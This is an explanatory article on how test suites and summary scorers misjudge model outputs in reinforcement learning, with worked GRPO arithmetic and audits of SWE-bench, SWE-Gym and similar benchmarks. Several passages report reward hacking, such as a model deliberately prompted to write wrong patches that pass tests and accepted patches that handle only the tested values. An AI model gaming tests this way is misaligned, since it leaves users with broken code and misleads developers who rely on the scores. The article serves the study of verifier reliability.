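# Reliability of verifiers without ground truth: test suites for code and reference-free evaluation of summaries

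## Why neither code nor summaries can be checked exactly

A verifier is a program or model that scores the output of a language model. Developers use the score to filter a model's outputs or to reward the model during training. For code, the verifier is usually a test suite, which is a set of inputs and the results a correct program should give. For summaries, it is often a second model that computes a score from the source text and the summary. But a broken program can pass its test suite, and a summary can score well while misstating its source.

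Researchers call training on automatic checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that the method is appealing because the reward takes little computation and needs no human annotation. Many researchers also assumed that the reward would be hard for models to game.

### The training loop

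In each round of training, the model, called the policy, writes several outputs for a task, and the verifier scores each one. An update then makes the policy more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones and less likely to produce outputs like the low-scoring ones. The next round starts from the updated policy. The score is the only information in this loop about whether an output was good.

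A score counts as high only against some baseline. Older methods trained a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that model and took the baseline from the other samples for the same task. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, gives each of the G samples in a group an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

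Here r_i is the reward of sample i and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the sample more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

Shao and colleagues drew 64 samples per question, but four are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose a policy writes four programs for one task, and the test suite passes two and fails two, so that the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out as +1, +1, −1, −1. (This divides by the full group size inside the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it. Dividing by one less gives ±0.87, with the same signs.)

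Now suppose the second program is wrong and passes only because no test triggers its bug. It still gets an advantage of +1, the same as the correct program. A perfect verifier would have returned 1, 0, 0, 0, giving advantages of about +1.73 for the correct program and −0.58 for each of the others. The mistake therefore raises the wrong program's advantage from about −0.58 to +1 and lowers the correct program's from about +1.73 to +1. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

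*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all four samples in a group receive the same reward, each reward equals the group mean and the policy learns nothing from them, however many were wrong. A test suite so lax that every program passes therefore gives no training signal.

### False positives and false negatives

A verifier that accepts or rejects can err in two directions.

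| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | true positive | false negative |
| **Output is wrong** | false positive | true negative |

In training, a false positive reinforces wrong behaviour and a false negative penalises correct behaviour. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. (The Youden index, one minus both rates, combines them in a single number.)

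The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts, and it can be very different from the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are correct, and a verifier has false-positive and false-negative rates of 10% each. It accepts 90 of the correct programs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the programs it accepts are wrong.

Summaries are usually scored on a scale, so the table applies only after someone chooses a cut-off. Without a cut-off, the corresponding error is scoring a worse summary above a better one. GRPO only compares samples with each other, so this error leads directly to a wrong advantage.

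The word "reference" also needs care, because it means different things for code and for summaries. A reference fix is the accepted human solution to a coding task, which many papers call the gold patch. Test builders use it to confirm that at least one real solution passes the suite, and a new program can look nothing like it and still be correct. A reference summary is a human-written summary with which a generated one can be compared, and here the comparison is one of wording or meaning, since a summary does nothing when run. "Reference-free" scoring of summaries does without the human summary. It still uses the source. (GRPO papers speak of a "reference model" as well, meaning an earlier copy of the policy that keeps training from drifting too far.)

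### A problem with an answer key

Some tasks can be checked almost exactly. If a mathematics problem has one right answer, such as 42, the checker extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a key that somebody wrote before training began. Even these checkers reject some correct answers. Xin (2026) audited four configurations of maths verifiers in *Where the Verifier Fails*. According to Gupta and Joshi, those configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the keyed answer.

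Better parsing would fix much of that. It would not help with programs or summaries, where nobody holds a complete key.

### Why programs have no general exact check

A program is correct if it gives an acceptable output for every valid input. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as (x, p(x)) ∈ R for every valid input x, where p is the program and R is the set of all pairs of a valid input and an acceptable output for it. A test suite contains finitely many inputs, and passing it establishes nothing about the program's outputs on other inputs.

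A tool that reads a program's text without running it cannot, in general, determine whether the program solves a task. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property, a result now called Rice's theorem. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, however its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Solves this task" is normally such a property.

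Suppose a tool could determine whether any given program computes squares. For any program *a* and input *i*, we can write a new program that runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then returns the square of its own input. The new program computes squares if *a* halts on *i*, and otherwise never returns anything. The tool could therefore determine whether *a* halts on *i*. This is the halting problem, which no procedure solves for all programs, so the tool cannot exist.

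The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it allows tools that are right about many and return no answer for the rest. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites it to support the view that a perfect verifier is not a realistic target. In ordinary coding tasks, it probably matters more that there are too many inputs to try and that the written task does not fully specify what the program should do.

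The Qwen Team give most of their attention to the second of these. People often cannot spell out what they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out. In tasks from real GitHub projects, the intent may depend on offline discussions, old project conventions or what the maintainers expect. Some of the instructions the team examined were only a few words long, and others referred to private Slack conversations. Even a clear request such as "Sort the customers by name" leaves open whether "de Vries" goes under D or V. Competent programmers could do either, but a suite that tests for one will fail the other, even though the request allows both.

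### Small input spaces and proofs

A program with few possible inputs can be checked exactly by testing all of them, given a trusted answer for each input and a time limit on each run. A function of one byte, for example, has only 256 possible inputs. But exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as inputs get larger. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion runs a second would take about 585 years.

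A proof can show that a program meets its formal specification on every valid input, which *P³* (2026) identifies as the difference from test-based code generation. Somebody has to write the specification, which consists of a precondition (which inputs are valid) and a postcondition (which outputs are acceptable for each). A proof checker then confirms mechanically that the program satisfies it. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker is given a proof along with the program. However, there is no guarantee that anyone will find a proof.

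In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) classify proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which have no false positives, and contrast them with imperfect verifiers such as unit tests and language-model judges. The "oracle" label fits when someone has already stated the theorem correctly, but it needs a condition for programs, because a checked proof "establishes correctness relative to the formal contract and its assumptions" (*Beyond Type-checking*, 2026).

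Agarwal and colleagues use a search task to show how a contract can be wrong. The program must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is missing. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from zero. A postcondition that only requires the returned position to hold a 20 also accepts position 3, so a wrong program can come with a valid proof. It is just as easy to write a postcondition that omits the −1 case and so rejects a correct program.

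*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One benchmark method computes how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero, though the benchmark had labelled the specification as strong. The paper's tool replaced the whole body of the method with "result := 0", and Dafny still verified the method. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

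In a benchmark of 218 methods labeled by hand, Silva and colleagues overturned 20 labels, 19 of them because a specification labeled "strong" was actually weak, meaning that it allowed more than one output for some input. Weakness is not always a fault, since some tasks have several right answers, and a specification that allows exactly one output can still require the wrong one. But weak specifications also cause problems outside benchmarks. Silva and colleagues recount an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. When researchers switched off the code that removed duplicate requests, the system still passed verification.

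Language models can also write specifications, but these don't always match the intent. In May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best model wrote a faithful specification for 77.8% of 581 programming contest tasks, and the other frontier models for 51.1% to 57.8%. They turned each specification into a runnable check and tried it on contest inputs, including ones that competitors had designed to break faulty solutions. The evidence that a specification matched the intent was therefore still a finite set of tests.

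### Why summaries have none

With summaries, the problem starts earlier than with code because there is no agreed relation R to test against. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary as a reduction of a source text that selects or generalises what is important in it. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what is important. She argued that a general-purpose summary is an illusion, because what a summary should be like depends on the situation in which it is used, who reads it and what they want it for. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, give the example of a contract, in which the seller and the buyer may care about different clauses. The right score depends on which of them the summary is for, and a verifier that receives only the contract and the summary lacks that information.

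Even for one reader, many different summaries can be good. Scialom and colleagues report how well expert ratings correlate with BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning the words of a summary are to those of reference summaries. The average correlation was 0.23 with eleven references per source and 0.12 with one. This difference suggests that a single human summary does not capture what a good one must contain.

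Quality also has several parts. A summary should be faithful, meaning that the source supports everything in it. It should also cover the main points, leave out the rest, and read well. Researchers divide quality up in different ways. In the ratings that Scialom and colleagues used, experts scored consistency (the share of facts in the summary that match the source), relevance (how well the summary includes important information and avoids excess), coherence and fluency. *HighRES* (2019) reviewed 26 papers and found no consensus even on whether people should judge a summary by itself or against other summaries.

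These qualities can conflict. Suppose a contract lets the seller cancel on 30 days' notice if the buyer misses two payments. "The seller may cancel on 30 days' notice" is shorter and easier to read, but it is false as a general statement. Restoring the condition makes the summary longer, and restoring dozens of such conditions in a long contract leaves something that is hardly a summary. Human-written summaries can have the same problem. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Abstractive Summarizer to Less-resource Language* (2020), eight people rated a generated and a human-written summary for each of ten articles. The human summaries scored much higher on readability but lower on accuracy. The study is tiny, and the paper suggests that raters sometimes mistook shared wording for shared content, so it shows little more than that the two ratings can diverge.

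Faithfulness is the only part of summary quality that a checker could in principle verify exactly, because it depends only on the source and the summary. The checker could split the summary into separate claims, look for support for each one in the source, and count the failures. Coverage compares the same two texts but also requires judging which omissions matter, and that depends on the reader. In practice, the claim-by-claim check is inexact too, because deciding whether a passage supports a paraphrase of itself requires interpreting meaning, and the models that do this make mistakes. Even a perfect check would leave most of the problem unsolved, since a summary that copied one trivial sentence from the source would always pass.

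## How test suites accept wrong code

A script turns a test suite into a reward by running the policy's code on each test, recording which tests pass, and converting the results into a number. The tests take different forms depending on where the task came from.

### Where the tests come from

The shortest test suites are lists of assertions, lines of code that call a function with fixed arguments and raise an error if the result differs from the expected one. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP ("Mostly Basic Programming Problems"), a collection of small Python exercises tested this way. *Dr. Boot* (2025) describes the format as usually one sentence of instructions, one correct solution averaging 6.8 lines, and three assertions.

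Tasks from programming competitions use input-output cases. The program reads an input as text and prints its answer, and a script compares the printed text with a stored answer. If a problem has several right answers, this comparison can reject a correct one, so the problem needs its own checking program.

Suites for larger tasks come from real software projects. On GitHub, a user reports a bug in a message called an issue, and a developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change that often contains both a fix and tests for it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) contains 2,294 tasks built from issues and pull requests in 12 Python projects. The model is given the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of edits to that code, without seeing the tests.

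Builders of issue-fixing benchmarks find informative tests by running them before and after applying the reference fix. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) identifies two useful kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, so passing it is evidence that a patch resolves the issue. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and helps catch patches that break something else. The benchmark drops any task without at least one fail-to-pass test. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) uses three runs: the old code, the old code with the new tests, and the old code with both the new tests and the fix. The second run shows whether a new test fails while the bug is still present.

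These suites often contain few tests that check the issue. *SWT-Bench* (2024), which reuses SWE-bench's data, reports an average of 2.9 new tests per pull request. Roughly two-thirds of those are fail-to-pass, so about two tests per task directly check the fix.

SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on patches that SWE-bench had accepted. The patches came from three coding agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened. Between 7.2% and 8.4% of the patches failed a test that the reference fix passes, not counting tests that check only coding style.

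### Scoring one wrong program

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the policy writes this:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns its middle element. The suite has three assertions:

```python
assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([9, 7, 8, 1, 2]) == 7
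```

Suppose a function meant to compute the median returns the element at the middle position of a list. It passes a suite of three tests if each test list has an odd number of elements and its middle element is the median. For [1, 2, 3, 4], however, the function returns 3, while the median is 2.5, the average of the two middle elements. The function is a false positive of this suite because it passes every test but is incorrect.

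Adding the even-length list as a fourth assertion lowers the function's all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, from 1 to 0. A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed drops only to 0.75. Under GRPO, the choice of reward can determine whether training encourages or discourages the function. In a group of four samples with one correct program, this function, and two programs that fail every test, all-or-nothing rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 give the function an advantage of about −0.58. Fractional rewards of 1, 0.75, 0, 0 give it +0.70, against +1.26 for the correct program.

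Fractional reward can still distinguish between samples when none passes every test, whereas all-or-nothing reward then gives no training signal. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared the two rules on several models. Fractional reward seems to speed up learning more than it improves final ability. Progress was clearly faster with it early in training. By the end, it was slightly ahead on pass@1, the chance that a single sample passes every test, but behind on pass@k for larger k, the chance that at least one of k samples does. In one comparison, only 97 training tasks were solved under one rule and not the other.

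The fraction also depends on the mix of tests. If the suite had nine odd-length lists and one even-length list, the faulty median function would earn 0.9. *Beyond Binary* (2026) treats the fraction as a weighted sum with equal weights, and argues that the weights should differ because some tests are much harder than others.

Some reward functions give credit to programs that pass no tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything, then spreads the remaining 0.4 over the tests. It gives this partial credit because the policy's programs often crashed or printed nothing, but a program can therefore score 0.6 with every answer wrong.

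With only the original three assertions, though, the faulty median function gets full marks under every rule.

### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a fault gives wrong results on a share q of all valid inputs, and the tests are inputs drawn at random. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − q. If the draws are independent, the probability that all n tests miss it is

(1 − q)^n

| Share of inputs affected | Missed by 3 tests | Missed by 105 tests |
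|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 97% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% |

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the coding benchmark MBPP has an average of 3.1 tests per task, and that an extended version, MBPP+, has 105.4. If the tests were chosen at random, even the longer suite would miss a fault affecting 1% of inputs about a third of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it to below 5% would take 299 tests.

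However, people choose real tests rather than drawing them at random. If half of all test lists had an even length, and few of them had two equal numbers in the middle, the median fault would affect nearly half of all inputs. Three random tests would miss it only about one time in eight. The three assertions above always miss it because whoever wrote them happened to pick lists of odd length. Choosing tests can also help, since a tester who thinks of the empty list will catch a fault that thousands of random lists might miss.

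So the number of tests is a poor guide to a suite's strength. A hundred variations on one list may catch few faults that the first one misses. The formula is still useful as a warning about rare faults, but n should count only tests that differ in ways that matter for finding faults, and nobody knows that number in advance.

Another consequence matters for training. A suite that accepts a wrong program will, barring tests with unstable results, accept it every time the policy writes it. Running the suite again doesn't help, and the mistakes don't average out over many samples. They are systematic errors, and they can cluster heavily by task. In one of Zhang's analyses of MBPP, 143 of 216 tasks showed no false positives at all among a base model's samples, which leaves all the measured ones in the other 73. (The same work trained models on both suites and found little difference in held-out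 scores at small scale, an experiment that belongs with the effects on training.)

### EvalPlus, the first large measurement

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) reported the first large measurement of the problem. They built a tool called EvalPlus and applied it to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python functions with an average of 9.6 tests each. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, but their method is still in use.

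EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT the reference solution for each task and has it write about 30 test inputs. It then generates many more by automatically altering these inputs, for example by adding one to a number or removing an item from a list. For about half of the tasks, EvalPlus also includes conditions that an input must meet, so that no program fails on an input the task doesn't allow. It then runs the reference solution and the candidate program on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The extended benchmark has 764 tests per task.

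Almost all of the 26 models scored lower on the extended tests. GPT-4 went from 88.4% of tasks to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the programs accepted by the original tests failed the extended ones. The largest relative falls were 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. The ranking also changed, as two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests scored above it on the extended ones.

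Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, or 11%. One solution, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because a missing pair of brackets changed the order in which Python evaluated a condition. None of the original tests revealed the error, so the suite accepted an incorrect human-written solution.

The most useful result for anyone building a suite is perhaps what happened when the researchers shrank it again. They tried several rules for choosing which of the new tests to keep:

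| Suite | Tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Original plus tests chosen for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Original plus tests that caught other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All selection rules combined | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full extension | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Tests chosen for branch coverage, which requires only that each branch of the code run at least once, caught few additional wrong programs. About four tests per task, picked because they had exposed real mistakes by other models, caught most of the wrong programs that 750 tests caught. This fits the argument about random draws, that a test's value depends on whether it reaches the faults models actually produce.

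### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

EvalPlus covered short functions. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) looked at patches to whole projects, examining 251 that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and found that some were incorrect. But patches that an agent happened to write may not show everything a test suite would accept. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) therefore had a language model deliberately try to write incorrect patches that pass a task's existing tests. The project's own test runner checks whether they pass.

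The sample consisted of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The paper's first version, dated June 2026, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacking model. The model got at least one patch accepted on 14 tasks, which the paper reported as 28.5% of tasks accepting an incorrect patch, though 14 of 49 rounds to 28.6%. Zhang later cited the 28.5% figure, as did Gupta and Joshi, who added that the rate was 18.4% when the attacking model had a single attempt.

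The November 2026 version corrects the earlier count of 14 tasks whose tests accept an incorrect patch. Rajan compared each of the 25 accepted patches with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on new inputs. Five matched the reference fix apart from trivial differences, and two more behaved the same way on every input tried. On three of the 14 tasks, all the supposedly incorrect patches that passed were correct. That left 11 tasks, or 22.4%, whose tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix.

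The November version also reports a stronger attacking model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and stricter ways of counting:

| What the accepted patch must do | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Behave differently from the reference fix on some input | 22.4% | 57.8% |
| Also look like a hack to a human reader | 16.3% | no person read them |
| Behave differently on an input that the issue states | 8.2% | 21.8% |

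The stronger model finds accepted patches on more than twice as many tasks, so the rate depends as much on the attacker as on the suite. It counts only the tasks where someone has found such a patch so far. Sonnet 5.5 reached 57.8% when shown 30 lines of the reference fix, which a policy in training would not have. Without them, its rate was 32.0%.

Most of the patches that the human reader classed as hacks handled the specific values in the tests without solving the general problem. The borderline patches solved the case in the issue but differed from the reference fix elsewhere.

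The sample is narrow. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and models from a single family wrote both the patches and the inputs used to compare them. Of the 91 accepted patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote without being shown the reference fix, 28 were identical to it. The model may have memorized these public fixes in training, or the shortest fix may be easy to find.

The June version offered some support from outside the audit. Across 134 models submitted to the benchmark's public leaderboard, success rates were 14.1 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks than on others of similar difficulty, as expected if models were benefiting from weak tests. The November version largely withdraws this argument. Randomly placed flags produced a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three miscounted tasks cut the gap to 7.6 points. The flags from Sonnet 5.5 gave a much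 larger gap of 28.6 points, but most of it reflects how easy those tasks are to pass in general.

Rajan also tried Sonnet 5.5 on newer benchmarks, with two attempts per task, one in which the model could see the tests and one in which it could not. Here a patch counted as wrong only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passes. SWE-bench Pro V2 accepted a wrong patch on 23 of 100 sampled tasks, DeepSWE 1.1 on 9 of 112, and Terminal-Bench 4.1 on 2 of 62. On another 35 of the SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks, a patch passed the benchmark's tests, but the extra checks did not settle whether it was correct.

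### Does "different" mean "wrong"?

Those 35 undecided tasks show the main difficulty with all these numbers. If the reference fix is right about everything the task requires, any wrong patch must differ from it on some input. But a patch that differs isn't necessarily wrong, because the difference may be on an input that nobody is supposed to use or in a detail that the issue leaves open.

Wang and colleagues investigated how often a difference in behavior between a generated patch and the reference fix means that the patch is wrong. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model both and has it write tests that pass on one and fail on the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from the three agents. They then inspected 77 of these patches by hand, using the issue, the code and the project's own tests.

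They judged 22 of the 77 patches (28.6%) certainly wrong and four certainly correct. They couldn't tell whether the other 51, about two-thirds, were correct. For example, one issue asked for figures in a plotting library to survive being saved and reloaded. The generated patch and the reference fix both achieved this, but after reloading, the reference fix kept one component of the figure available and the generated patch left it empty. The issue doesn't mention that component, so there is no basis for calling either behaviour wrong.

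From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all accepted patches are incorrect. If every undecided patch were wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. Better testing can't narrow that range much, because no one has decided what the software should do in the undecided cases.

Counting only differences on inputs that the issue states, as in the last row of the table above, removes most of the ambiguity but also excludes many real faults. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged wrong, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke something unrelated, which an issue would seldom mention. Six only partly fixed the problem, three made irrelevant changes that caused trouble, and two had plain coding errors. The 8.2% in Rajan's audit therefore probably understates the share of tasks that accept wrong patches, and the 22.4% may overstate it.

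Even for small exercises, a longer test suite is a useful second check but can't be treated as ground truth. Zhang found that 15.30% of the MBPP solutions accepted from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model failed the extra tests of MBPP+. During training, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that the extra tests rejected. Zhang classified all of them under written rules that a person had approved, and could confirm only 47.57% as wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36.4% to 60.5%. In the remaining cases the extra tests were often at fault. Some rejected correct code, some used inputs the task did not allow, and some required a convention that the task never stated. The confirmed share had been 68.84% under the first set of rules, and it fell as closer inspection found more reasons not to count the programs as wrong.

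### What agents actually submit

An attacking model can show which wrong patches a test suite accepts, but for training it matters more how often agents that are trying to solve the task produce wrong patches that pass. Rajan looked for such patches in public sets of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's work on a task. Developers use successful trajectories as examples for new models to imitate, so a wrong patch that earned the reward becomes one of those examples.

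Rajan checked 873 rewarded trajectories from SWE-smith, a set used to train a 32-billion-parameter coding model. In 19.4% of them, the final patch behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the issue describes. A review then judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The share was 5.4% for trajectories from R2E-Gym, another training environment built from real projects. A second pass through the rest of SWE-smith's 5,016 trajectories brought the number of wrong fixes there to 324. The review also found nine wrong fixes among 384 patches (2.3%) sampled from Open-SWE-Traces, a newer set released by Nvidia. In two of those nine tasks, the tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same pull request, so a patch could earn full reward without addressing the issue.

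Language models wrote the inputs that exposed the differences and decided which differences amounted to a wrong fix. No person labelled the cases. Rajan describes the counts as lower bounds, because the checks can miss faults and several models had to agree before a case counted in the later audits. That description is fair for missed faults, but agreement gives less protection against models of the same family sharing a mistaken interpretation of what an issue requires.

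The number of wrong patches an audit finds can depend heavily on which differences it counts as faults. Rajan tested 1,344 accepted patches from five of the highest-scoring models on the DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard. Of these, 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference solution on at least one requirement stated in the instructions. Two models both classified 47 of the 542 as wrong. A stricter review, also by a model, confirmed 12 of the 47, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided, so the confirmed rate was 0.9% of the patches tested. TestJack, another audit of the same benchmark, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. It used other models and attempts, so the two results are not directly comparable. But 43.5% is close to the 40% of Rajan's patches that differed from the reference, so much of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5% may come from what each audit counts as a fault.

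## How test suites reject correct code

A test suite can also reject a program that does what the task asked. When the tests come from a pull request, their author usually wrote them to confirm that one particular fix worked. Such an author has no reason to allow for other fixes, so the tests can depend on details that nobody could learn from the issue.

Tests sometimes reject correct code because they depend on a name that the issue doesn't specify. In an example from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a user filed an issue requesting that pylint, a tool for checking Python code, read type hints when it draws class diagrams. The reference fix put some of the work into a new function called get_annotation, which the test file imports but the issue never mentions. A patch that does the same work under another name fails with an import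 error before any tests run.

Tests can also reject correct code by requiring exact wording. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, describe an issue in the astronomy library Astropy whose requested fix is an error message that lists the missing required columns. The test accepts only one exact message, so a clear message with different wording fails.

A test may also require a specific behavior when the issue allows several. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a date-entry widget in the web framework Django that crashed on very large years. The issue requires only that the widget stop crashing, but the test also requires it to return the string "0-0-0". The widget already returns whatever the user entered for other invalid dates, and a patch that does the same for very large years fixes the crash but fails the test.

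Other tests check for work that the task description does not mention. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems with the function nthroot_mod. The SWE-bench task made from it describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

A test can fairly require a detail that the issue leaves out if the surrounding code settles it. If every function in a project raises the same type of error for bad input, a developer can be expected to do the same. Aggarwal and Hu therefore ask whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write after reading the issue, without seeing the tests or the original fix. By this standard, a test can be good for its own project and still be a bad reward. The pylint developers, for example,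 knew the name of their new function, but a developer working from the issue would not.

### Why admission checks miss the problem

Builders usually check only that a task has fail-to-pass tests before admitting it, and an unfair test can easily be fail-to-pass. In the pylint example, the tests fail on the original code because it has no function called get_annotation, and they pass once the reference fix adds it.

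The check cannot reveal a false negative because it runs only one correct program, the one the tests were written for. Finding a false negative takes a second program that someone has judged to be correct. Aggarwal and Hu note that this makes overly strict tests harder to detect than weak ones. A wrong patch that passes proves that a test is weak, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong.

### Two benchmarks under audit

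Human reviewers had already screened SWE-bench Verified for this fault. Three experts examined each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found flawed tests or descriptions in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced particular implementation details; in 18.8%, they checked functions that the description did not mention; and 5.1% had other faults.

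These tasks were selected because a model often failed them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 16% of all 500. The audit did not cover the other 362.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and audited that too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). The broken tasks include some whose tests check too little, which leads to false positives. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, 141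 of them mainly because the tests required something the instructions did not state.

Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models the issue and tests for each task in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro, and flagged a task only if both models classified its tests as too strict. This flagged 23% of the Verified tasks and 35% of the public Pro tasks. On Verified, the 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

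To check the flags, the researchers had a model loosen the suspect requirements and then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. With the looser tests, 61% passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through, and when they did the same to tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% passed. The gap supports the flags, but some of the 61% are probably wrong patches that the stricter tests rightly rejected.

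Counts also depend on the definition. Wang, Xu and He recorded only one Verified task whose tests require an unstated literal value, the Astropy task, so they evidently did not count the "0-0-0" test.

### The SWE-Gym audit

False negatives in a benchmark make models look worse than they are, and in a training set they also change what a model learns. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang et al., 2025) introduced a training collection of 2,438 Python tasks from real projects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu et al., November 2026) audited the SWE-Gym tests and then measured how the audit affected training.

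Removing duplicates and unusable tasks left 2,265 tasks. For each one, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately read the issue, the reference fix, the relevant code and the assertions in the fail-to-pass tests, then judged whether any assertion could reject a correct patch. Neither model had access to the task's solve rate. The audit flagged every assertion that at least one model identified as possibly rejecting a correct patch.

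To check its suspicion, each model then acted as a coding agent. It wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the flagged detail, and ran the tests on it. The task counted as faulty only if a flagged assertion rejected such a fix and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. The alternative fixes had little else wrong with them, since 98.3% passed every pass-to-pass test.

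The two models reviewed each other's fixes and debated the case on 374 tasks, mostly ones where their ratings differed or were uncertain. This cleared 171 tasks. One case that debate could not settle was an issue in the medical-imaging library MONAI. The issue describes a function that mishandles arrays with no dimensions, and illustrates the underlying cause with a plain integer. The test checks both an integer and an array. One model argued that the issue concerned only arrays, while the other argued that a fix had to address the cause and therefore handle integers too. Running code shows that the test rejects an array-only fix, but someone still has to decide whether that fix is correct.

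For many faulty tasks, Zhang and colleagues tried adding the missing requirement to the issue text, almost always leaving the tests unchanged. They accepted a repair only if two models classified it as not revealing the solution and the new version passed when the audit was rerun from the start. This worked in 184 of 588 attempts. They removed the tasks they could not repair, including those whose tests used private names that no fair description could mention. The remaining 1,087 tasks form a new collection, SWE-Gym-Verified.

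### What the audit found

Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. Both models upheld this verdict for 963 of these tasks, and only one model did for the other 128. About half of the verdicts involved tests that required behaviour the issue did not request. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth. These categories overlap because a task could have several faults.

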